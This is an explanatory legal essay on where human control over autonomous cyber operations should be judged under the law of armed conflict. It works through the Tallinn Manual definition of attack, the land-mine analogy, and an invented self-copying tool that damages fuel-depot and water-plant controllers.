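# At which decision point should human control over a cyber operation be assessed?

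## The stages of a cyber operation and the idea of human control

A cyber operation is the use of cyber capabilities to achieve an objective in or through computer networks. Armed forces and intelligence services use these operations to collect information, disrupt an opponent's communications and, much more rarely, break computer-controlled equipment. Most of these operations injure nobody. The term *cyber attack* covers only operations that could reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects.

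Several people make the decisions behind a cyber attack, and they may make them years apart. A government or military command approves a campaign, programmers write a tool, and an operator releases it. The tool may then copy itself between computers and do its damage with nobody watching. If it damages something it should not have, whether humans were in control may depend on which decision we examine. The law of armed conflict, the body of rules on how parties to a war may fight, does not specify which decision to examine. Diplomats and researchers have debated human control over autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but they have focused almost entirely on drones, missiles and other hardware.

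### The five stages

Campaign authorization is the decision by a minister, head of government or senior commander to allow a set of operations for a stated aim. These leaders know the state of the conflict, what they want from the campaign and what kinds of target they are willing to hit. They usually know little about the software, and they may approve the campaign before anyone has chosen a tool. Their approval fixes the aim and the permitted class of targets for everybody below them. They can withdraw it later, which stops operations that have not yet begun but does not by itself affect a tool already released into a network.

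Tool design is the writing and testing of the software, including the conditions under which it will spread or act. Programmers, testers and the officials who set their requirements make the decisions at this stage. They know better than anyone how the tool behaves, at least on the machines they tested, but they often do not know where, when or against whom it will be used, and it may go unused until there is a suitable campaign. The longest-lasting part of their work is the encoded constraint, a limit they write into the tool in advance, such as a condition that must hold before it does any damage. Someone can rewrite the constraint until the tool is released. After that, every copy keeps the released version unless the designers also built in a way to send out changes.

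Deployment is the decision to release a particular tool against a particular target at a particular time. A commander, or an operator acting on a commander's authority, makes this decision. This person has the most recent intelligence about the target and its surroundings, but knows the tool mostly from its documentation and test results. For many tools, release is the last moment when a human can simply decline. Afterwards, the operator cannot change the target, add a condition or delay the release, and can recall the tool only if its designers made that possible.

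A propagation step occurs each time the tool copies itself or moves to another computer. No one has to decide anything at this stage. The tool applies its designers' rules to whatever computer it reaches, and checks only the features they programmed it to check. A person may be following its progress through reports it sends back, or may have no connection to it. Undoing the step is hard because the new copy is on someone else's computer.

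A payload step is one act in which the tool produces its intended effect on a computer or on equipment that the computer runs. Any harm happens at this step. The trigger is again a condition that someone chose earlier, and it can fire without anyone knowing at the time. Engineers can restore a wiped computer from a backup, but they have to replace a ruined pump.

That order is logical rather than chronological, since programmers often finish a tool long before anyone authorizes the campaign that uses it. Not every operation has all five stages. An operator who types each command inside a single network may use a tool that never copies itself, and then the payload step is as much a human decision as any step before it. Human control is harder to assess when people make no decisions after deployment and the harm comes later.

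A decision point is a moment at which a person settles something about the operation that stays fixed in later stages. Authorization, design and deployment are decision points by their nature. Propagation and payload steps are decision points only if someone arranges for a person to make a decision there, and whether law or ethics requires this is part of the dispute.

### Software without real-time direction

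An autonomous cyber capability is software that carries out tasks through networks without real-time human direction, using either fixed rules or AI. Some writers define autonomy more narrowly. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Kerstin Vignard expected machine learning to separate automated weapons from those with real autonomy in decisions. She also showed that this distinction is hard to maintain, because network defences already respond to threats too fast for a human to observe or control in real time. She asked, but did not answer, at what point such an "automated" response becomes autonomous.

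The wider definition is more useful for assessing control. A tool with three fixed rules and a tool with a trained model both act when no person is choosing, so any human choice came earlier. The tools differ in how well the people who made that choice could foresee its effects, which is usually harder with a trained model.

Cyber tools tend towards autonomy because programmers have to decide in advance what the software will do. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) made this point in introducing *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume of legal essays from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. They wrote that cyber capabilities had included highly autonomous features for more than a decade, and that the best-known case was Stuxnet, the worm that came to light in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2010. They expected AI to increase the autonomy, speed, power and scale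 of operations. The problem of control predates this use of AI and arises even with quite simple programs.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply to any attack. *Distinction* requires the parties to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only against fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker can expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack*, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), require the attacker to verify targets, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

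To apply these rules, a person has to know what the target is, what else the attack will hit, and how much military advantage the damage would bring. In a bombing raid, one headquarters has most of that knowledge at about the same time. In a cyber attack, it is divided among people working at different stages. The designer knows what the tool does to a given machine, the deploying commander knows which sites use such machines, and the authorizing official knows why damaging them matters. Possibly no single person knows all three. Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase broad enough to cover more than one of these people. The duty to cancel or suspend is the hardest to apply, because it presupposes that someone can still stop the attack.

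### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The demand for meaningful human control is that humans keep substantive, not merely formal, control over the use of force. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Richard Moyes, the head of the British disarmament NGO Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013. Heather Roff, who began working with Moyes on the idea a year later, tells its history in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

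Moyes asked for meaningful human control over "individual attacks". Its elements included adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who plan and carry out the attack. Article 36 left most of the rest open, including how the idea related to existing law. Roff is not surprised, because Moyes told her privately that the idea was a political concept meant to get states to negotiate a ban.

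The individual attack was chosen deliberately as the unit, however, because distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply to attacks, and it made sense to assess control at the same level. Moyes also wanted to confine autonomous systems in time and space so that people could anticipate their effects, for example by geofencing (keeping a machine inside a mapped area) or by limiting size, weight and power. These limits are designed for physical machines. Software that copies itself doesn't run out of fuel as a drone does, and its closest equivalent to a geofence is an encoded constraint, which commonly limits what the tool acts on more than where it goes. Attacks by software are also harder to count. A missile strike on a bridge is clearly one attack, whereas a single release of software may cause damage at a dozen sites on different days.

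Roff argues that humans control force through processes, rules and authority delegated down a chain of command, rather than through physical control of the weapon. Nobody has physical control over an arrow or a bomb once it is on its way, she says, and nobody who worked on the concept of human control ever required a human to press a button for every shot. In a paper for UN delegates in April 2016, she and Moyes accordingly described control at three nested levels: before, during and after a war.

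If Roff is right, a cyber tool is not out of control merely because nobody steers it. The drawback of her reading is that the 2013 formula focused on the attack and the operator, while the 2016 version also gives weight to rules that people set long before. In a cyber operation, those people may not be the operators. Roff grants that the real difficulty is how much authority a human may permissibly delegate, but she leaves it unresolved.

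### How cyber fell outside the debate

States at the United Nations discussed autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate meetings. From 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons, met yearly to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and in late 2016 they set up a formal group of governmental experts. Other UN expert groups had worked on the security of information technology since 2004, after Russia first raised the subject in a 1998 resolution. Vignard found almost no overlap between the two sets of participants, who usually came from different sections of their foreign ministries. Outside experts and campaigners could attend the weapons meetings, while the cyber groups consisted of 15 to 25 states and admitted no observers, not even other governments. The cyber groups did not discuss the duty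 to review new weapons or meaningful human control, which delegates at the weapons meetings discussed at length.

Delegates to the weapons talks discussed cyber operations as a danger to weapons, and agreed that states developing weapons with autonomous functions must consider safeguards against hacking and false data. They "studiously avoided" the topic of weapons that consist of software alone, according to Liivoja and Väljataga. In consultations on cyber issues in December 2019, states noted that autonomous features might make the technology much less predictable, but did not conclude that this changed the basic legal questions. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential restatement of the international law on cyber operations, acknowledges in its definitions that worms and "software agents" can operate autonomously, but does not discuss the legal consequences.

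The United States issued an early national policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. Its drafters exempted "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber systems for cyberspace operations". According to Vignard, people familiar with the drafting described this as a pragmatic decision rather than a principled one about categories, because working through the special issues raised by cyber would have delayed a directive that the department urgently needed for robotic systems. Liivoja and Väljataga give the same two reasons, shortage of time and fear of added complexity, and rely on *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the directive. Neither account is an official record, and both may come from the same few people, though these people were close to the events.

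The exemption removes requirements for design, testing and approval. Under the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), developers must design weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (Roff considers this essentially the same demand as meaningful human control.) Testing must give sufficient confidence that a system will complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or seek more input from the operator. Outside a few exempt categories, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. If developers later change the intended targets or environment so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the system, they must get both approvals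 again.

The department therefore looks for human judgment over physical weapons at several points, namely at design, before fielding and in use. This does not extend to cyber tools, because the 2023 text again exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The law of armed conflict still binds the people who use such tools, but they have no additional policy on where human judgment belongs. Shortage of time is a much better explanation for the omission in 2012 than for its repetition in 2023, and the accounts of the drafting cover only the first version.

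The January 2023 version of the directive is the most recent one in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated on 26 March 2026. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that tasks the Pentagon with rewriting the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), published on 23 September, still treated the directive's senior review as a current requirement and revising the directive as one remedy under debate. The 2023 text, including its cyber exemption, is therefore the latest that can be relied on, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon will keep the exemption in the new version.

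### A worked example

The following case is invented. Its facts stay the same wherever it comes up again.

Programmers write a tool that copies itself from computer to computer. On each computer it checks for one model of industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery such as pumps and valves, and it acts only where it finds one. Two years later, during an armed conflict, a military authority approves a campaign against the enemy's fuel depots. An operator releases the tool once. It copies itself to 2,400 computers and finds and damages 14 controllers of the right model, 12 at fuel depots and 2 at a civilian water plant.

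The operation consists of one authorization, one design and one deployment, followed by 2,400 propagation steps and 14 payload steps. No human decides anything after the release. Nothing malfunctions either. The encoded constraint works as the programmers intended, and the tool does no harm to the great majority of the computers it reaches. But the constraint selects controllers by model, not by whether they belong to a fuel depot, and one in seven of the controllers that meet the condition belongs to the water plant.

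The authority approved a campaign against depots and did not mention water plants. The programmers had written a narrow condition two years before the campaign existed. The operator aimed at the depots with a tool that could not tell a depot from a water plant. At the plant, the software did what it did everywhere else, and nobody was there to notice that the target was different. The example leaves open whether anyone knew, or could have found out, that the plant used the same controllers, and opinions about who was at fault will depend on this. Which of these decisions should be examined to determine whether humans controlled the attack, or should they be examined together?

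## What counts as a cyber attack and when it begins

To judge whether the military authority, the programmers or the operator controlled the attack on the fuel depots, we first have to know which part of the operation was the attack. The definition of a cyber attack that lawyers widely use makes it fairly clear what kind of harm counts. It is much less helpful for deciding when an attack begins or how many attacks one piece of software can carry out.

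### The Tallinn definition

The definition of a cyber attack comes from the Tallinn Manual, which about twenty lawyers and technical experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre. Rule 30 of the first edition, *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), defines it as any cyber operation, offensive or defensive, that is "reasonably expected to cause injury or death to persons or ...". The second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2017), keeps the same wording as Rule 92.

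The Manual is not a treaty and is not binding. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), a study of eleven cyber operations that took place after the Manual's first edition came out, found it unclear whether states were ready to accept its rules. There is more agreement on this rule. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's online page *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, which collects states' positions, operations expected to cause death, injury, damage or destruction are widely accepted as attacks. There is still disagreement about which other operations count.

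The experts derived their rule from Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Violence separates an attack from other military operations. But it cannot mean only blast and impact, because everybody accepts that chemical, biological and radiological attacks count, and these usually have no such effect on their targets. The experts concluded that the violence must lie in the consequences, and they determined which consequences by looking at the harms the Protocol tries to limit elsewhere, such as loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects. Someone who starts a fire by changing the settings of an electricity grid's control system has carried out an attack, even though they only sent commands.

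An operation's consequences make it an attack, whoever the target is. The words "against the adversary" could suggest that only operations against the enemy's forces are attacks, but the experts rejected that reading because it would make the ban on attacking civilians meaningless.

An operation's consequences determine whether it is an attack, so the harm does not have to occur on the computer that the attacker breaks into. Opening a dam's gates through its control system is an attack if the water foreseeably destroys what lies downstream, even if the control system is undamaged. Deleting data is an attack if it harms people or physical objects. States including Denmark, Norway and the United States have also said that foreseeable indirect harm counts. The Toolkit's example is the death of intensive-care patients after a cyber operation on an electricity network cuts off their hospital's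 power.

Espionage, such as copying an enemy's files, and psychological operations fall outside the definition because they involve no violence. The experts also excluded trivial damage.

The words "reasonably expected" mean that an operation is judged by the harm that could be expected beforehand. An operation that a firewall stops is still an attack if it would otherwise probably have caused the harm. Sabotage that the victim mistakes for a mechanical fault is also an attack. The Toolkit notes that there is little support for the view that the attacker must have wanted the harm. Israel's government says the expected consequences must have some likelihood and a close enough causal link to the act.

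The definition does not specify whose expectation counts, though. In the worked example, the programmers could expect their tool to wreck one model of controller wherever the tool found it, while the operator could expect damage at fuel depots and perhaps none at a water plant. The 2013 commentary comes closest to addressing this problem in a passage about infected email. Under that passage, someone who unknowingly forwards a harmful attachment has not conducted an attack, but the originator has. If the person forwards it knowingly, both have. So what people know helps determine who the attacker is, and an attack can have more than one attacker. The experts did not extend the point to people who write software for others to release.

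### Loss of function

Few recorded cyber operations have caused physical damage. Far more have stopped something from working, and the main dispute over the definition of a cyber attack is whether that counts as damage.

The first edition records a disagreement among its experts over whether interfering with an object's functionality counts as damage. Some thought it did not. Most thought it did if repairing the object meant replacing physical components, but this majority split over cases where reinstalling the operating system would be enough. A few experts counted any loss of usability, including one that engineers could fix by restoring data. The group also considered an operation that blocks email across a whole country without damaging the system. Most members said that the law did not yet treat this as an attack, though a minority expected that governments would call it one if it happened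 in a war.

France and Israel have published two of the most detailed state positions, and the Toolkit reproduces both. France expressly rejects the Manual's material test. It treats an operation as an attack when the targeted equipment no longer provides its service, even temporarily, if the adversary must act to restore it. Israel requires expected physical damage, so a loss of function counts only if physical damage causes it or is expected to follow from it, as when cutting the power to a military airfield makes an aircraft crash.

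| What it takes to restore the object | Experts in 2013 | France | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing physical parts | Damage, for the majority | Attack | Attack if there is physical damage |
| Reinstalling the operating system | Majority divided | Attack | Not an attack, unless physical damage will follow |
| Restoring data | Damage, for a few | Attack if the service was lost | Not an attack, unless physical damage will follow |
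| Nothing, because service returns when the operation stops | Not an attack, for the majority | Not an attack | Not an attack, unless physical damage will follow |

States disagree about whether a cyber operation that disables a system without physically damaging it is an attack, and both sides have reasonable arguments. Israel argues that the term "attack" has required physical damage since it entered the law of armed conflict, which is why nobody treated certain kinds of electronic warfare, economic sanctions or the seizure of property as attacks. Ireland argues from the purpose of the rules. If a loss of function does not count, a belligerent could shut down civilian electricity, banking or communications and might not have to observe essential rules that protect civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees with Ireland and holds that an operation designed to disable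 a computer or network is an attack whatever means the attacker uses.

*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a UNIDIR paper published in July, identifies 24 states whose published positions mention the notion of attack. Six take what the paper calls a restrictive view, which requires physical harm or its equivalent. Twelve take an expansive view and count at least some operations that cause no physical damage as attacks. The other six mention the term without developing it or say that it needs more study. The latest positions included, from Colombia and Slovenia in 2025, are both expansive.

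Two to one is a clear lead, but most states have said nothing, and the labels are Biggio and Kastelic's own. Some of these labels are open to dispute. New Zealand's government counts "loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic read this as permanent loss and class it as restrictive, while the Toolkit lists New Zealand among the states with a wider view. The states classed as expansive also differ from one another. Costa Rica counts ransomware, even though the victim may get the data back. Pakistan's list of cyber attacks includes spreading fear among civilians through disinformation, which is far from an act of violence in the ordinary sense.

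Governments also disagree about whether data count as an "object". If they do, deleting them is damage even if no machine stops working. Biggio and Kastelic found that, of the 11 states that have addressed the question, seven consider data an object, two do not and two are undecided.

None of this looks close to being settled. Articles of War's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*, a post in a 2026 series on the NATO centre's annual conference, sets out five possible thresholds. Under the strictest, no cyber operation is an attack, because none involves violence in itself. Under the broadest, an operation can be an attack if it merely corrupts data. Only the strictest seems to have no public supporters. A permanent UN forum on the security of information technology began work in 2026, and the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) announced a forthcoming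 document on upholding the law of armed conflict when using these technologies. The NATO centre began a project for a third edition of the Manual in 2021, but Biggio and Kastelic still took their account of the restrictive view from the 2013 edition.

This dispute does not affect the worked example. The tool physically damages 14 controllers, so even Israel would accept that there was an attack, but it is still necessary to determine when the attack began.

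### The land-mine analogy

A missile arrives soon after launch, so it seldom matters whether we call the launch or the explosion the attack. The distinction matters more for malware, which can stay inactive for months before it takes effect.

The Tallinn experts decided when a cyber attack begins by analogy with land mines. When diplomats negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, they discussed whether laying a mine was an attack, and their "general feeling" was that an attack exists "whenever a person is directly endangered by a mine laid", even if nobody steps on it. The experts reasoned that introducing malware that acts after a delay, or when a particular event occurs, is already an attack if the intended consequences are grave enough, whether or not the malware ever activates. They said the same of defects built into a product at the factory. Some of the experts agreed that an attack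 need not succeed, but thought that it took place only when the malware activated or the specified event occurred.

This reasoning comes from the 2013 commentary. The second edition supersedes the first and made changes to both the rules and the commentary, so the passage on mines may differ even though Rule 30 and Rule 92 are worded identically. The analogy and the dissent are therefore best cited to the 2013 edition.

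In the majority's view, a cyber attack begins when the attacker introduces harmful code into something outside their own machines. Writing a program and leaving it on a military server is therefore not yet an attack. If someone hides a flaw in a controller on the assembly line, the attack begins then, possibly years before the controller reaches a pump.

The analogy is imperfect because the diplomats' test was whether the mine directly endangers somebody, while the experts' conclusion depends on the consequences the attacker intends, whether or not the tool directly endangers anyone. For many tools, this difference doesn't change the result. A mine under a road endangers whoever comes along next, with no further human decision. Malware that sits beside a controller and is set to wreck it at midnight needs no further decision either.

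An implant that waits for a command is more like a loaded gun in a locked room near the target than like a mine. Unless it misfires or a stranger learns to trigger it, it endangers nobody until its owner decides to use it. The experts' phrase about "a particular event" could be read broadly enough to include the owner's command, but the comparison with mines does not support that reading.

Such implants are probably common. Chung (2018), in *Nation-States and Their Cyber Operations in Planting of Malware in Other Countries*, thought it reasonable to conclude that states plant malware in one another's infrastructure in peacetime, for possible use later. They have an incentive to plant it early because the other side may repair a software flaw before a war starts. Some implants are logic bombs, which act when certain conditions are met, and others are trapdoors, which only let their owners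 back in. Chung asked whether planting them violates sovereignty or the UN Charter's ban on force and found the law unsettled. Whether planting them is an attack under Article 49 is a separate question. An attack in that sense is also different from an "armed attack", the Charter's term for what entitles a state to use force in self-defence.

The majority's rule gives an awkward result for implants planted in peacetime. Suppose a state plants an implant in a power station and triggers it three years later, during a war. If the planting was the attack, it took place before the law of armed conflict applied, and the officer who sends the command in wartime is only completing that earlier attack. It is hard to believe that the precautions were due in peacetime and not when the officer acted. Treating the command as the attack, or at least as a new one, avoids this result.

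The diplomats' idea of direct danger suggests a better rule, which is that an attack begins once the software can cause harm without any further human decision. An attack with a self-triggering tool begins when the operator releases it, and an attack with an implant that needs a command begins when the operator sends the command. This rule is an inference from the mine discussion, and no state has adopted it in these terms, but it keeps the sound part of the majority's analogy without treating every dormant implant as an attack.

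It is harder to say when an attack begins if the tool copies itself. Unlike a mine, which stays where soldiers put it, the tool in the worked example starts on a computer that may be many steps away from any controller. One could argue that nothing is directly endangered until a copy arrives next to a controller, so the attack begins at that propagation step, which nobody sees. This rule would be of little use to the people who have to take precautions, because they could not tell when the attack had started, whereas a commander can at least identify the moment of release in advance.

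The dissenting experts' view has one practical attraction. If the attack happens only at activation, anyone who can disable the tool between release and activation can still prevent the attack. On the majority's view, the attack is already under way during that period, and the question is whether someone can suspend it. The duties to plan carefully and verify targets come before the attack on either view, so the timing dispute affects them less than one might expect.

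### Booby traps

Booby traps seem an even closer comparison, since they too go off only when something triggers them. Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defines them as devices or material made to kill or injure, which function unexpectedly when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. The Tallinn experts saw no reason code could not be such a device. They imagined an email to a worker at a water treatment plant, apparently from the worker's doctor, with an attachment that stops the purification process so that soldiers who drink the water fall ill.

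However, the definition excludes software that harms only objects, and it requires a person to be deceived into some ordinary act. The tool in the worked example damages machinery and triggers itself when it finds the right controller, so it is not a booby trap. Samuel White's *Tripwires to Trojans* (Articles of War, 2025) proposes a broader definition of a cyber booby trap that would include foreseeable harm to property and essential systems, but an ordinary human act would still have to set the trap off.

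The comparison is more useful for the duties that come with laying a trap. Under Protocol II, belligerents must record where they place mines and booby traps and remove them after the fighting. White points out that a digital trap, unlike a physical one, can spread across networks and borders. A record would have to list things like code signatures and address ranges, and removing every copy may be technically impossible. These duties depend on whoever lays a device being able to find it later, but an operator who releases a self-copying tool may lose track of it within hours unless its designers made it report its position. If release is to count as the attack because laying a mine does, the operator still lacks the means of finding the device that a minefield map gives a soldier.

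### One attack or fourteen

When an attack begins is a separate question from how many attacks there are. The dissenters on timing could still say that the worked example contains a single attack, which began when the first controller broke and continued until the last one did. The Tallinn commentary on mines does not address how many attacks there are.

If release is the attack, there was only one attack. The operator acted once, against a set of targets the campaign had authorized, and the 14 payload steps are the attack's effects. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 28* treats the launch of self-spreading malware as one attack in a similar hypothetical case. A state's cyber operators write the malware to destroy consoles in an enemy command system and add a restriction meant to stop it from activating elsewhere. They still expect a moderate likelihood that it will escape and destroy consoles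 of the same type at a university in the enemy state and at many universities in a neutral one. *Scenario 28* adds up the civilian damage expected in the enemy state and, on the approach it finds better supported, in the neutral state as well. It then weighs the total against the military advantage of disabling the command system.

If every harmful effect counts as an attack, there were 14 attacks. They hit separate controllers, possibly on different days, and each controller broke because the software's condition was met there.

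Whether we count one attack or 14 changes how the law treats the damage at the water plant. Assume that the depots are lawful targets. If there was one attack, the damage to the two civilian controllers is incidental, and the attacker must weigh whatever part of it could have been expected against the advantage of disabling the 12 controllers at the depots. If there were 14, two of them struck only civilian objects and brought no military advantage, so the attacker could defend those two only as mistakes. The Tallinn experts accept that defence when the attacker reasonably believed that the target was lawful and had done what the law requires to verify it. Software has no beliefs, so to find someone who was mistaken we have to go back to the operator or the programmers, and then we are examining release or design again.

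That is a good reason to count the release as one attack, but doing so lets the attacker pool the military advantage from several targets. The more depots a release covers, the more military advantage can be weighed against the damage at the water plant, so a wider and less discriminating release could be easier to justify than a narrow one. Additional Protocol I already forbids one kind of pooling, in which an attacker bombards a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were one. The Tallinn experts applied this prohibition to cyber attacks in Rule 50. The rule does not exactly fit software that acts at scattered sites, but the concern behind it still applies.

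The original formula for meaningful human control required a human operator to take a positive action in each attack. If the operation counts as one attack, the operator's decision to release the tool is that action, and the remaining question is how much the operator knew about where such controllers were in use. If it counts as 14 attacks, none of them includes a human action, so every attack fails the test, at the depots, where everything went as planned, as well as at the water plant. Because the test gives the same result for both outcomes, it doesn't measure what most people who ask for human control are worried about.

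The 2,400 copies do not add to the number of attacks. At most 14 of the 2,400 computers that the tool reached, or about 0.6 per cent, had a controller for it to damage, and it did nothing harmful to the rest. Nobody looking at a single copy would reasonably expect it to cause damage, but anyone looking at the release as a whole certainly would. The expectation of damage makes the operation an attack, and it belongs much more naturally to the release than to any single act of copying.

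Some of the copies still mattered, because the tool may have needed to pass through a chain of ordinary office computers to reach a depot. The experts describe a cyber operation that switches off a target's defences before an air strike as part of the attack, and copies along the route play a similar role. The 2013 commentary also discusses malware like Stuxnet, which spreads widely through civilian systems but damages only specific enemy equipment. The experts did not consider it an unlawful weapon because of that spread, since the rule on uncontrollable effects does not cover harmless spread.

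This assumes that copying is harmless. If a faulty copying routine had crashed the office computers so badly that their owners had to reinstall the software, France would consider the loss of service enough to make the operation an attack. Israel would consider it an attack only if physical damage was expected to follow.

### Operations below the threshold

Suppose the tool freezes the 14 controllers without damaging them, and engineers can restore them by reinstalling their software. The programmers, the operator and the release are the same as before, and the water plant still stops. France would call this an attack, but Israel would not if no physical damage was expected to follow from the stoppage. The Tallinn majority would be divided. There may therefore be one attack, fourteen or none, and if there are none, a test of human control over "attacks" would not apply.

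Biggio and Kastelic discuss a comparable case, in which an armed force releases data-wiping malware into the control system of a power grid that supplies a military and a civilian data centre. The force expects the malware to delete data, including social security records, but to cause no physical damage. On the expansive view, the force must follow all the rules on attacks, and malware that spreads through the data centres without distinguishing military from civilian data would be indiscriminate. On the restrictive view, the force need not weigh the loss of civilian data against the military advantage, but it must still take constant care to spare civilians, because that duty covers military operations generally.

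Lawyers disagree on whether cyber operations that fall short of an attack may target civilians. Biggio and Kastelic write that such operations, with exceptions such as espionage, may be directed only against military objectives. The Tallinn experts wrote in 2013 that the principle of distinction prohibits a cyber operation against civilians only when it amounts to an attack. If they are right, neither that principle nor a demand for human control over attacks would apply to a self-copying tool that a state released to lock civilian records in thousands of offices, even if nobody monitored it or could recall it.

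## Control at campaign authorization

A minister who authorizes a set of cyber operations approves all of them, including those that lock civilian records and those that wreck pumps. Which of those operations count as attacks therefore matters less if we assess human control at campaign authorization. The argument for assessing control at this stage has four steps.

1. The authority that approves a campaign sets its aim, the permitted class of targets and the limits on how to pursue them.
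2. Everyone who acts later works within those terms and has no power to widen them.
3. Whoever sets the terms for everybody else makes the decision that matters most.
4. We should therefore judge human control by how that authority decided.

This is a reconstruction, and the writers who supply the best support for it stop short of its conclusion.

Ordinary air operations are good evidence that people at the end of the process act on decisions made by others. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, retells a scenario that the researcher Merel Ekelhof published in 2018. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer reviews an enemy position before it becomes an approved target. A fighter pilot then receives the mission, an intelligence briefing and the target details, which are also in the aircraft's targeting systems. Bad weather hides the target, and the pilot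 has to trust that superiors validated the target properly, that the F-16's computer will suggest the right moment for release and that the weapon will hit the right place. The pilot never gathers intelligence or does legal analysis. Jensen adds that artillery crews, and most others who fire at what they cannot see, work in much the same way.

A pilot who attacks a target that somebody else selected exercises little control from the cockpit, yet few people would call the attack uncontrolled. An operator who releases a cyber tool against a network that somebody else selected is in a similar position.

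Ekelhof concludes that control in military decision-making is distributed, which does not mean that it belongs to whoever approved the campaign. In her scenario, the crucial work is the targeting cell's examination of one particular position. The scenario is a good reason to look beyond the person who pulls the trigger, but a much weaker reason to look only at the minister.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Jensen also quotes, wrote in 2016 that a commander who sets the rules of engagement (standing orders on when and against whom forces may fight) exercises one kind of control, a commander who orders a particular attack exercises another, and the person who carries out the order may exercise a third. She found no agreement on the level at which human control must occur. Her distinction makes it hard to accept that setting the terms always matters most. The commander who sets the rules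 influences every operation in the campaign but settles few details of each, while the operator settles many details of one. If the state should never have attacked the enemy's fuel supply, the authorization was at fault, but if a tool aimed at a depot hits something else, the mistake may well have come later.

### "Those who plan or decide"

Governments argued about a version of this question in the 1970s while negotiating Additional Protocol I. The draft of what became Article 57 imposed precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to the conference records that Jensen cites, the Swiss delegation complained that the phrase was unclear and might burden junior personnel with a responsibility that normally belonged to their superiors. Switzerland said it would interpret the duties as applying only to the high command. Delegates from Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands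 and Sweden raised similar concerns.

The 1987 commentary on the Protocol accepted that the complaint had some basis. It also reported that a very large majority of delegations wanted one provision to cover all situations, including close combat, where a low-ranking officer may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. The high command had to train such officers well enough to decide correctly.

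This history counts against assessing control only at the top, because most states chose not to reserve the precautions for senior commanders. The precautions still apply to senior commanders. Jensen denies that Article 57 requires human judgment in targeting at all, but he applies the phrase to every level of command, including strategic commanders who are not cyber experts but make significant decisions about cyber tools. He also applies it to the people who develop and review weapons, which is more disputable.

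The wording is particularly hard to apply to campaign authorization because it covers people who plan or decide upon an *attack*. A minister who approves a campaign before anyone has chosen a tool, a site or a date has decided that there will be attacks, but has arguably not planned or decided upon any one of them. The duty of constant care, which is not limited to attacks, fills part of this gap. The Tallinn experts wrote that the duty binds everyone involved in a cyber operation and that planners may never ignore the effects on civilians. But the standard is vague, and it would be hard to show that a minister had breached it merely by approving a lawful class of targets.

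The experts also noted that the operator who carries out a cyber attack may not know what the target is. The operator then has to verify only what is feasible in the circumstances. So the less a superior tells the operator, the more of the responsibility for checking should stay with the superior.

### How the United States authorizes operations

The control an authorization provides depends on what it contains, and governments keep much of that secret. Public information about the United States shows how widely authorizations can differ.

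Under President Obama, several agencies had a say in proposed cyber operations. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) describes a process with delays and no one clearly in charge of settling disputes. When the military planned to sabotage computer services that Islamic State was using, officials argued for weeks over whether to notify the countries that hosted them.

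President Trump loosened the process in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). CyberScoop reported that it gave the Department of Defense unprecedented authority to approve cyber operations without going to the White House. Paul Ney, then the department's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it allowed the delegation of "well-defined authorities to the secretary of defense" for time-sensitive operations. Because the memorandum is classified, outsiders cannot judge how well defined those authorities are.

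Congress passed a public authorization in the same year, in section 1642 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019. The section applies when the president and the secretary of defense determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an active, systematic and continuing campaign against the United States in cyberspace. They may then have Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the campaign. The secretary must report to the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of an operation. The section names four adversaries and a purpose but no class of target, so someone at a lower level has to choose it.

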